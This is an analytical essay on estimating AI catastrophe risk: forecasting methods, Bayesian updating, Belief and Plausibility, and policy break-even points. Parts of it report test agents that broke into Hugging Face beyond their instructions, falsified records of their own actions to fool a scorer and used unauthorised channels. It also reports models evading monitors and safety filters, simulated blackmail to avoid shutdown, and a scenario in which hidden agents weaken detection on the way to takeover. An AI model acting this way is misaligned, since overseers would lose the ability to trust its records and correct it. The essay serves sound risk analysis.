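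In METR's tests before release, Mythos 5.1 did very well in a contest to train a small language model quickly, though METR thinks Anthropic may have trained it on similar tasks. It performed below expert level on open-ended research and on a test of conceptual reasoning. METR concluded that the model probably could not reliably carry out frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because such work gives little clear feedback and requires judgement about what to try next.

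Overpowering humanity would presumably require even more of that judgement, over months or years and against people who adapt. No test has shown an AI system that can do this, so the first claim is still an extrapolation from a steep trend. Measuring how close AI systems are to this ability is also getting harder. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident than before in its assessment of one unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

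### Whether systems pursue unintended aims

The evidence for the second claim is much better. OpenAI's instructions allowed the agents to use only the specified weakness. In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task and unethical. Yet of 533 agents that were exchanging messages when the attack began to spread, more than 90% quickly joined it. At least one refused, noting in its reasoning that the plan was malicious.

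However, the agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the investigators' account suggests that they sought power to use after the test ended. Anthropic describes a similar pattern in its staff's use of Mythos 5.1. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, the model got around safety filters or permission checks, and it did so to finish the user's task rather than to pursue an independent goal.

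Some of the agents' behaviour is harder to explain as an attempt to pass. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that agents often helped one another when this did not help with their own task. But an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to cooperate in certain situations, which could explain the behaviour. The investigation's terms did not cover that training.

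A reader of Cotra's post suggests that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description, because the system is simply trying very hard to complete its task, and hiding information or influencing the evaluator happens to help. This is probably right about July, but it does not answer the usual argument that AI will seek power, which assumes only that power is useful for most aims and does not depend on malice. Still, nobody has observed a system pursuing an unintended aim across many tasks for months, which a takeover would probably require.

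### Whether they resist correction

Most of the dramatic examples come from simulations. In 2025 Anthropic described experiments in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. In a follow-up, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe agents that covertly changed code and that mislabelled transcripts to influence later outcomes. The researchers designed these situations, so the results show that a model can behave this way but not how often it would in ordinary use.

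The July incident is better evidence because nobody designed it to produce deception. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain falsified entries. The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious trials. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the full report that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Cotra points out that people reviewing the agents' behaviour might rely on the same records.

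According to the release for the International AI Safety Report, models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. This makes honest behaviour during a test less reassuring than it used to be. It also weakens some of the alarming results, because a model that recognises a blackmail scenario as a test may be playing the part the scenario seems to call for.

In July, correction was late but it worked. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and OpenAI later deactivated the main model involved. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The third claim, in the sense that matters, requires a system to keep going after competent people have discovered it and tried to stop it, which the July agents did not do.

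### Whether this could become permanent

Cotra says that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She is judging how severe the behaviour was, not estimating the probability of takeover. In her account of how the rest might happen, agents set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company and weaken the systems that would detect it. They recruit newer and more capable models, while the company hands more and more of its work to AI. Eventually governments and armies depend on systems the operation controls.

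She expects frontier agents to be able to take the first of these steps within six months, by about the end of February 2027. One reader thought she was forecasting a takeover by then and replied that most ways of defeating humanity, such as a sudden robot coup, would not be available so soon. Another pointed out that her date applies only to the hidden operation.

The later steps require people to fail repeatedly to notice or respond. The message boards in use since May show that a company can miss a lot, or at least fail to stop it. But the July attack also led to an outside investigation and wide publicity, and future agents would face more suspicious opponents. So the incident does little to settle Carlsmith's fifth premise, on which his reviewers disagreed most. A hidden AI operation that survived a determined search would be much stronger evidence for that premise.

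### How a developer can rate its own models' risk as low

Anthropic regularly rates the risk that its models will contribute to a catastrophe through misalignment. Its concern is that a model could use its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. In October, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026 Anthropic called it very low for a new model, Mythos Preview, but higher than for earlier models. On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described the risk from the company's most capable public model as very low.

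In August Anthropic raised the rating to "low", and it kept that rating for Mythos 5.1. It believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating, but recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, some of them its own, had made it less certain. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, refers to three incidents among 141,006 runs that Anthropic had reviewed, or about one in 47,000, and asks whether the company can now confirm that there were no others.

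Such ratings concern current models under current safeguards, so people who work for AI companies can accept them and still give a high p(doom), as Neel Nanda does with his estimate of at least 10%. In April Anthropic admitted to errors in its training, monitoring and security. It did not consider them dangerous yet, but said they reflected a standard of rigour "that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

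A more capable model can be more dangerous even if it behaves better. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model and the one that probably posed the greatest alignment risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the company's analogy of a seasoned mountain guide, who may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice would because a skilled guide can take them to more dangerous places. If a new model is half as likely as the old one to attempt something harmful but three times as likely to succeed, the risk rises by half.

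Small risks also add up over successive models. If a company releases 20 models and each has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, it could reasonably call the risk from each one low, yet the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 9.5%. These numbers are only illustrative, because Anthropic has not published probabilities for its ratings. For the same reason, nobody can say whether "low" is above or below the superforecasters' 0.38%.

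The ratings depend heavily on not having found anything worse. The August report's most important claim, according to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), is that models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight. If so, oversight would probably have caught a dangerous model, which makes a clean record good evidence of safety; otherwise it is much weaker evidence.

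Results from Mythos 5.1 weaken this claim a little. In one test of whether a model can complete a forbidden side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22% of attempts when it could not reason in writing first, and in 13.9% when it could. Mythos Preview succeeded in 15% of attempts in both settings, against a weaker monitor. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, so its staff would notice at least one. At a 22% success rate, three independent attempts would all go unnoticed only about 1% of the time. But the attempts may not be independent, because a method that evades a monitor once will probably work again.

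Outsiders have other reasons for caution. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises an earlier rating partly because AI models did much of the judging, and argues that in places "the card’s reassurance outruns the evidence". The safeguards a company relies on may also not be running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports an eleven-month gap in one such safeguard. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, which is a reason to trust its honesty, but not its control over its systems.

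### What it takes to move from 0.38% to 3%

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% and the AI experts' was 3%. The odds are about 0.0038 to 1 and 0.0309 to 1, so a person needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8 to move from the lower figure to the higher one:

0.0309 ÷ 0.0038 ≈ 8

Since no probability can exceed 100%, such evidence must have had at most a 12.5% chance of occurring if AI does not cause extinction. An event that a sceptic expected anyway can't meet this condition.

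Suppose someone had asked forecasters before July whether AI agents would break into a real company during a test in 2026. The table shows how the incident should change their estimates, depending on how likely they had thought it was in each case.

| Probability if AI will cause extinction | Probability if it will not | Likelihood ratio | 0.38% becomes | 3% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 0.40% | 3.2% |
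| 60% | 30% | 2 | 0.76% | 5.8% |
| 40% | 5% | 8 | 3.0% | 20% |

In the first row, both sides had expected the incident, so it barely changes either estimate. The incident may still be illegal, expensive and frightening, but this affects the calculation only if such an incident is more probable in a world where AI causes extinction. The same reasoning applies to larger disasters. Suppose a forecaster shared the LEAP superforecasters' 70% estimate for a deadly or very costly AI-driven event by 2050, and put extinction at 0.38%. If she learned only that such an event had happened, she could raise her extinction estimate to at most 0.54%. She could justify a larger change if the event happened next year or in a way she had thought nearly impossible.

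A surprising event should raise an estimate of catastrophic risk only if it is more probable in worlds where AI ends in disaster than in worlds where it doesn't. An event with a 2% probability in both would be surprising, but its likelihood ratio would be 1, so it should not change the estimate. Cotra lists five things she had been very wrong about before the investigation, including the number of agents and their willingness to make sacrifices for one another. She has a plausible argument that these discoveries are more probable in worlds where AI ends in disaster, because agents that cooperate can hide and persist more easily than an agent working alone.

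Two sceptics who both put the risk of extinction at 0.38% may also have to react differently to the same incident. Suppose extinction can happen only if AI systems act against their instructions on a large scale. One sceptic thinks this is 10% likely and would have a 3.8% chance of causing extinction. The other thinks it is 95% likely but would have only a 0.4% chance of causing extinction, because people would contain it. If the July incident persuades the first sceptic to raise 10% to 80%, his overall estimate rises to 3%. The second can raise 95% to 100% at most, which gives 0.4%. To raise her estimate further, she would need evidence that people can't contain such systems.

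### Confirmed prediction or security failure

Cotra considers the attack on Hugging Face a major warning shot, and possibly the last one. People worried about AI had long predicted that systems trained to score well would learn to cheat, conceal the cheating and ignore limits that got in the way. In July hundreds of agents did all of this without anyone asking them to. Those who predicted it deserve some credit, particularly over anyone who had said that AI systems would only follow instructions, but less over sceptics who also expected systems trained to pass tests to cheat on them.

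Other people think the test was badly run. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, given many of them tasks that were impossible as specified, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. Wijk and colleagues think those filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. One of Cotra's readers asks why OpenAI did not use machines with no connection to the internet or to one another. The agents also never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period the investigators examined. On this view, the incident is a security failure like others, and the remedy is better isolation and monitoring.

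The two readings are largely compatible. Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why so many of them joined an attack that they described as unethical in their own reasoning. Their behaviour supports the second claim and, to some extent, the third. People eventually stopped the agents, which is evidence against the fourth claim, but only mild evidence, because the agents were making little effort to hide from people and a more capable system might try to.

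Finding out why the agents behaved as they did would provide better evidence. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the developer's planned fixes would remove it, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave these questions out of the August investigation. If OpenAI could trace the behaviour to a few faulty training tasks and remove it permanently, worried forecasters should lower their estimates somewhat. If the behaviour kept returning in new models despite repeated fixes, sceptics who had expected it to be fixable should raise theirs.

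## Whether a single probability can express the uncertainty

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued that nobody has an estimate good enough to guide a government, and that the figures people give are guesses that look like measurements. They reissued the essay in autumn 2026 because talk of p(doom) was influencing policy more than ever. At about the same time, the economics writer Tim Harford made a similar complaint in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). He suggests that people make up a number because they find it frustrating to keep all the considerations in their heads. One of his examples is Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who had put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

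### Three ways to convince a sceptic

If Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, nobody would believe them without evidence. They think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways: by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

They think induction fails because AI catastrophe lacks close precedents, though they treat this as a matter of degree. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might change by 20% depending on which past data it uses, but that is accurate enough for setting premiums.

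Deducing a probability requires a reliable model. In one Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes works out that a thief is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel hidden in one of them, and can therefore state the exact chance of catching him on a given night. Asteroid risk can also be estimated from a model, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and data from nuclear tests help physicists calculate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. For AI, people have estimated how much computing power human-level systems need by comparing them with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind this comparison far weaker than those about asteroids, and the comparison doesn't address whether people could control such a system.

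That leaves judgement, and careful people's judgements differ enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The experts' upper-quartile estimate was at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower-quartile estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as an AI that cools the planet to make its computers run faster.

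### Why a good record says little about small risks

A forecaster who can't explain her estimate might point to her record. Narayanan and Kapoor challenge this defense with a thought experiment about two forecasters who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The first always gives the true probability. The second does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Their forecasts differ on only 1% of the questions, and the second forecaster's score is very slightly worse on those.

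Suppose a forecaster never gives a probability below ε. Under the logarithmic score, a standard way of marking forecasts, this limit worsens her average result by roughly ε², while luck makes individual results vary far more. Distinguishing her from a forecaster without the limit would therefore take on the order of 1/ε⁴ questions, or a hundred million when ε is 0.01. Under the Brier score, another standard method, it would take on the order of 1/ε⁶ questions, or a trillion for the same ε.

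These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. About 1,000 would be enough if every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%. An ordinary record would still not reveal the habit. A special test made up of rare events might, but only in a field with enough of them to ask about, and AI risk has too few.

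Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring pushes estimates up. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, which gives her a reason to choose a figure from the upper part of her range. More exactly, they say in a footnote, the score rewards her for reporting the mean of the range, which may be well above the median. But reporting the mean is not an exaggeration, because it is the right figure for someone who has to make one bet, as the discussion of Bates's simulation showed.

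### What a government owes its citizens

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who act on a forecast must therefore be able to explain it to the public, and they can do so only if the forecaster has explained it to them. Anyone can publish odds for a horse race without giving reasons, because other people are free to ignore them, but people would have to obey a ban on open AI models, which anyone may now download and run. The ban would hurt the people and companies that benefit from these models, and they could fairly ask for a better reason than somebody else's unexplained estimate.

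Narayanan and Kapoor object only to one use of one kind of forecast. In their 2026 preface, they say that quantitative forecasting is generally good and that Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel. They favour forecasts of measurable things, such as changes in the labour market or military spending on AI. Forecasters can build a relevant record on such questions, and the policies that depend on these forecasts are usually less drastic.

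The outcome being forecast also has to matter. When the essay first appeared, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but the question defined parity by results on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and they thought governments could learn very little from those results.

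One reply is that a government's decisions imply a probability even if it refuses to state one. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and reduce the probability of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. The rule is worth its cost if the probability without the rule is above 0.1%. Officials who accept these figures but reject the rule as too expensive are treating the probability as lower than that. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar judgement when they claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A commenter under their essay asks how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk.

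People who state a number are also easier to hold to account. Carlsmith's readers could see that he had doubled his estimate, which they might have missed if he had called the risk "serious" both times. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people misread numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her p(doom) of 15% techno-optimistic, a label they thought would fit a figure about a thousand times lower. But if Khan had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have noticed the disagreement.

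Uncertainty doesn't favour doing nothing either, because even a small chance that the risk is high can greatly raise the overall probability. Suppose an official thinks the risk is most likely 0.01% but sees a one-in-ten chance that the worried experts are right and it is 10%. Her overall probability is about 1%, a hundred times the value she considers most likely. This reasoning is easy to abuse, since anyone can attach a small probability to an enormous disaster and demand action. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. The official therefore needs some evidence for her one-in-ten estimate.

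Narayanan and Kapoor discuss only the reasons why forecasts may be too high, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. That is persuasive if the developer is the one being imposed on. But people living next to an explosives store would expect its owner to prove it was safe. If AI might kill bystanders, a government that permits its development exposes them to a danger they never accepted, and they too could ask for reasons. Officials who call the risk negligible should therefore have to give reasons, as should those who call it 10%.

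### Belief and Plausibility

A single probability doesn't show how much its holder doesn't know. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends adding two other quantities that show this. He separates randomness, such as which face of a die will land upwards, from ignorance, such as not knowing what someone has drawn on the faces. In one study, AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises, but experts still don't know how far real leaders would follow such advice.

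Lohn's main example is a six-sided die of which a person has seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank.

| Quantity | Value for a star | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Belief: the strength of the evidence for it | 1/6 | One side definitely has a star |
| Plausibility: what remains after subtracting the evidence against it | 4/6 | Only two sides definitely have no star |
| Probability | 1/3 | One of the three sides seen has a star |

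The gap between Belief and Plausibility, 3/6, measures the person's ignorance. To get a single probability of 1/3, she has to assume that stars are as common on the hidden sides as on the visible ones.

For AI, Lohn writes an expert's position as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). The Belief in catastrophe is C and its Plausibility is C + I. He calculates the probability from the first two numbers alone:

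p = C / (C + N)

Two very different positions can then give the same probability.

| [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

An expert who gives the first set of numbers claims to know everything relevant and sees the outcome as a matter of chance, like getting two heads from two fair coins. An expert who gives the second set has almost no evidence either way. A government advised by the second expert should look hard for more evidence, but the first expert would say there was none left to find.

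The second expert's 25% depends heavily on the formula. If she instead divided her ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, her probability would be 49.9%, while the first expert's would still be 25%. So a policymaker can learn very little from her 25%. Someone who prefers ordinary credences could express much of the same difference by saying that the second expert's estimate has very little resilience, but she would have to disclose this if she reported Lohn's three numbers.

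The numbers may also help show where people disagree. Lohn takes two groups from an earlier study, which put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 25% and 0.1%. Both could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if their positions were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]. They would then agree about the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it. Lohn offers this only as a mathematical possibility, and he expects that the groups' Beliefs did differ, given the reasons they gave.

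### Combining two experts who disagree

Lohn next imagines that expert A is 15% certain of catastrophe and expert B is 20% certain. An analyst who wants to combine them must first decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. Suppose both experts are certain about the rest, so that their positions are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The analyst multiplies each of A's numbers by each of B's:

- Both say catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
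- Both say no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- They contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Yager's rule counts the contradiction as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the other numbers by 0.71 so that they add up to 1, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Both rules treat the experts as independent sources. If A and B have drawn different conclusions from the same articles, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which here is the geometric mean of odds that Bates used. The table also shows the result of pooling, and the result if the analyst treats the 85% and 80% as ignorance instead.

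| Meaning of the 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Logarithmic pooling | 17% | 17% |
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |

The combined Belief ranges from 3% to 32%, depending on what the experts meant by their figures of 15% and 20%. If an analyst doesn't ask them, the analyst's own assumption about what they meant determines the result.

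Dempster's 4.2% is lower than either expert's figure, which makes sense if both started at 50% and separate evidence lowered each estimate, since the combined evidence should lower it further. But if both had started at 1%, and separate evidence had raised them to 15% and 20%, ordinary probability theory would give a combined figure of about 81%. AI researchers mostly read the same papers and discuss the same incidents, so pooling usually seems more suitable.

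Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce paradoxes. Suppose one expert is 99% certain that AI will bring prosperity, another is 99% certain that it will bring catastrophe, and both give the remaining 1% to AI changing little. Dempster's rule discards every combination of outcomes in which the two experts contradict each other. The only outcome left is that AI changes little, so the rule assigns it a probability of 100%, although both experts thought it very unlikely.

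Lohn also admits that Belief and Plausibility are attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that they may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them. He expects that some alarmingly high Plausibility figures for AI may lead governments to act more aggressively, but any claim that nobody has investigated has a Plausibility near 100%. He advises policymakers to keep asking for the probability of a catastrophe, and to ask also how strong the evidence is for and against it.

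### Ranges, and the purpose of a figure

Another way to admit ignorance is to give a range, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) cites an estimate, with 90% confidence, that the chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001% and 7% a year. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the chance of such a war within fifty years would be 0.05% at the lower end and 97% at the upper end.

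Policymakers and journalists tend to turn a range of probabilities into one number, often its midpoint or one of its ends. They may also decide that nobody knows anything and ignore the risk. Rowe and Beard argue that a wide range with a high upper end is a reason to give the risk more attention, particularly if the upper end stays high after long research. They give the example of climate scientists, who have not been able to rule out extreme warming after a century of work. The argument is weaker for AI because researchers have had much less time and data. A high upper end for AI may mean only that nobody has found a way to lower it, which is a good reason to fund research but not yet to take drastic measures.

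How precise a figure needs to be depends on its purpose. Rowe and Beard distinguish three:

- Prediction, as when a government compares the cost of a measure with its expected benefit. This requires an accurate probability.
- Prioritisation. Someone choosing between two dangers may need to know only which is more likely.
- Coordination. People who disagree about the exact risk can still work together if they all accept, say, that it is above 0.1%.

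A figure can mislead when people use it for a purpose its author never intended. The economist Nicholas Stern included a probability of human extinction in his 2006 review of climate change because he needed a discount rate, which determines how much less future benefits count than present ones. He chose the highest rate he thought anyone could justify, and others have since quoted the probability as a forecast. Martin Hellman, who studies nuclear deterrence, deliberately understated the risk of nuclear war so that more people would take his estimate seriously.

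A later review, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), examined 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and rated ten methods for producing such figures on four criteria. Its informal ratings of five of the methods are below.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness for policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
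| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Average of a survey | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured questioning of experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting a large scientific model | High | High | Very low | High |

None of the ten methods was best on every criterion. All the sources on AI relied at least partly on opinion, most commonly simple survey averages. The last method in the table works for pandemics, climate and asteroids, where scientists already have large models to adapt. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. It could include the links between steps that Bates's simulation left out, but someone would still have to supply the probabilities.

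Researchers can disagree widely even when they have data and share a model. Two teams used the same simple model to estimate the risk that influenza research would cause a pandemic, and their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million. Disagreement on the scale seen in AI forecasts therefore also occurs in subjects with data, though in the influenza case outsiders can at least check which inputs caused it.

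Beard and colleagues recommend structured questioning for AI, in which experts explain their estimates, see one another's reasons and then revise. The researcher David Manheim used a related technique with specialists in infectious disease. Many at first disputed that a natural disease could kill a billion people. He asked them for a fundamental reason it was impossible, then what such a disease would have to be like, and most then gave fairly similar estimates. One still called it impossible, but now gave the reason that public health measures would always stop the disease in time. Others can examine that reason, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor ask of forecasts.

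Beard and colleagues also praise the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports how likely something is separately from how confident its scientists are in that judgement. An AI forecaster could do the same by writing "3%, with low confidence". That would convey much of what Lohn wants to know without new mathematics.

### Policies that depend on the number

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. Whether a policy meets this standard depends on its break-even point, which is the probability of catastrophe at which it is just worth its cost:

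break-even probability = cost / (loss from the catastrophe × share of the risk removed)

Suppose a government values the loss of eight billion lives at $1 million each, or $8,000 trillion in total. The costs and effects in the table are invented for illustration.

| Policy | Cost | Share of extinction risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate and monitor AI agents during tests | $10 billion | 1% | 0.0125% |
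| Halt the development of frontier AI for several years | $20 trillion | 25% | 1% |

The first policy is justified whether the risk of extinction is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimate, or 3%, as the AI experts do. It would probably be worthwhile even if AI could never cause extinction, because it would also prevent break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. The halt is justified at 3% but not at 0.38%, so a government considering it has to judge which group's estimate is more accurate.

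One of Hanania's readers thinks that risks of 2% and 17% call for much the same response. In this example they do, because both are above the break-even point of 1%. If the halt removed only 5% of the risk, the break-even point would rise to 5%, and the two figures would lead to opposite decisions. If instead the government counted the loss as a thousand times greater because it also valued future generations, the break-even point would fall from 1% to 0.001%, far below even the superforecasters' estimate. People who argue about a halt may therefore disagree more about its effects, or about the value of the future, than about p(doom).

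The share of the risk that a halt would remove is especially hard to estimate, and surveys that ask only for the probability of catastrophe don't measure it. According to another commenter under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, scientists can describe fairly clearly what would happen if nobody tried to prevent harm from asteroids or climate change, but they can't do so for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a product that people will buy. A halt might even increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of restrictions in general, and a higher p(doom) would then be a stronger reason to oppose it.

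A policy can be worth its cost at every estimate of the risk and still be far from sufficient if the risk is high. If the risk were 20%, better isolation during tests would reduce it by only 0.2 percentage points. The commenter who questioned Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence similarly argues that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high. A government could meet both requirements by preparing now for a halt it may never order. It could work out how to verify that companies had stopped, and announce in advance which findings would lead it to order the halt. Preparing would cost far less than halting, and the government could delay the more expensive decision until it had better evidence, provided the evidence arrived early enough to use.

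## Why researchers who share the evidence still disagree

A government that postpones a decision until it has better evidence is counting on that evidence to bring the estimates closer together. Debate alone had not done so in the 2022 tournament, so in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study to find out what kept the two sides apart and which events by 2030 might reduce the gap. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the study an adversarial collaboration, a method in which opponents work together to agree on what evidence would change their minds.

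### Eight weeks of argument

The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the chance above 10%. It began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

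The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read essays by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with a member of the other group, where each had to summarise the other's view.

| Median probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
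|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Some accounts of the study cite the starting medians, 0.1% and 25%, and others cite the final ones. In both pairs, catastrophe means only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. This definition excludes a future in which billions of people live permanently under the control of AI, which most definitions of p(doom) include.

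The final medians are about 20 percentage points apart, but odds are a better measure of the gap. The odds are 1 to 4 for the concerned group and about 1 to 832 for the sceptics, so they differ by a factor of about 200. A sceptic would therefore need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach 20%. Eight independent observations with a ratio of 2 each would be slightly more than enough. By comparison, going from 0.38% to 3% takes a ratio of about 8.

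The gap had been even larger at the start, a factor of about 330, but argument explains little of the narrowing. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to give AI risk attention after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

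Misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. At the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other group had written. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the sceptics had left out an important argument. The concerned group had argued, as Nate Soares had in his review of Carlsmith, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Rosenberg and colleagues also accept that people may be able to summarise an argument before they fully understand it.

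When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the groups' median estimates were 32% and 1%, so they disagreed about more than whether a few people in remote places would survive.

Such small changes of mind are less surprising given the results of other adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025), about 34% of the scholars asked described some change of belief, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could run experiments together, which isn't possible for events in 2100.

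### The search for cruxes

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers would substantially change a person's estimate. The institute had participants make ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spend about an hour on each of four others. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated what each person's estimate of catastrophe would have to be if the event did not happen.

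They were looking for events that were both reasonably likely and informative, which are hard to find for someone with a very low estimate. Because today's estimate has to equal the average of possible later ones, a sceptic at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to any result that would raise her to 1%.

The table gives each group's medians for five of the events. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they don't always average out to the group's overall estimate.

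| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| A developer tries to disable its own AI after it seeks power | 30% | 30% / 18% | 5% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
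| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The METR question was the best crux for bringing sceptics and concerned participants closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a typical pair: Blake, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant who puts it at 22.9%.

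| | Blake | Yael | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR makes the finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| METR does not make it | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Averaging their views on how likely the finding is gives about 22%, so the gap they should expect in 2030 is

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7

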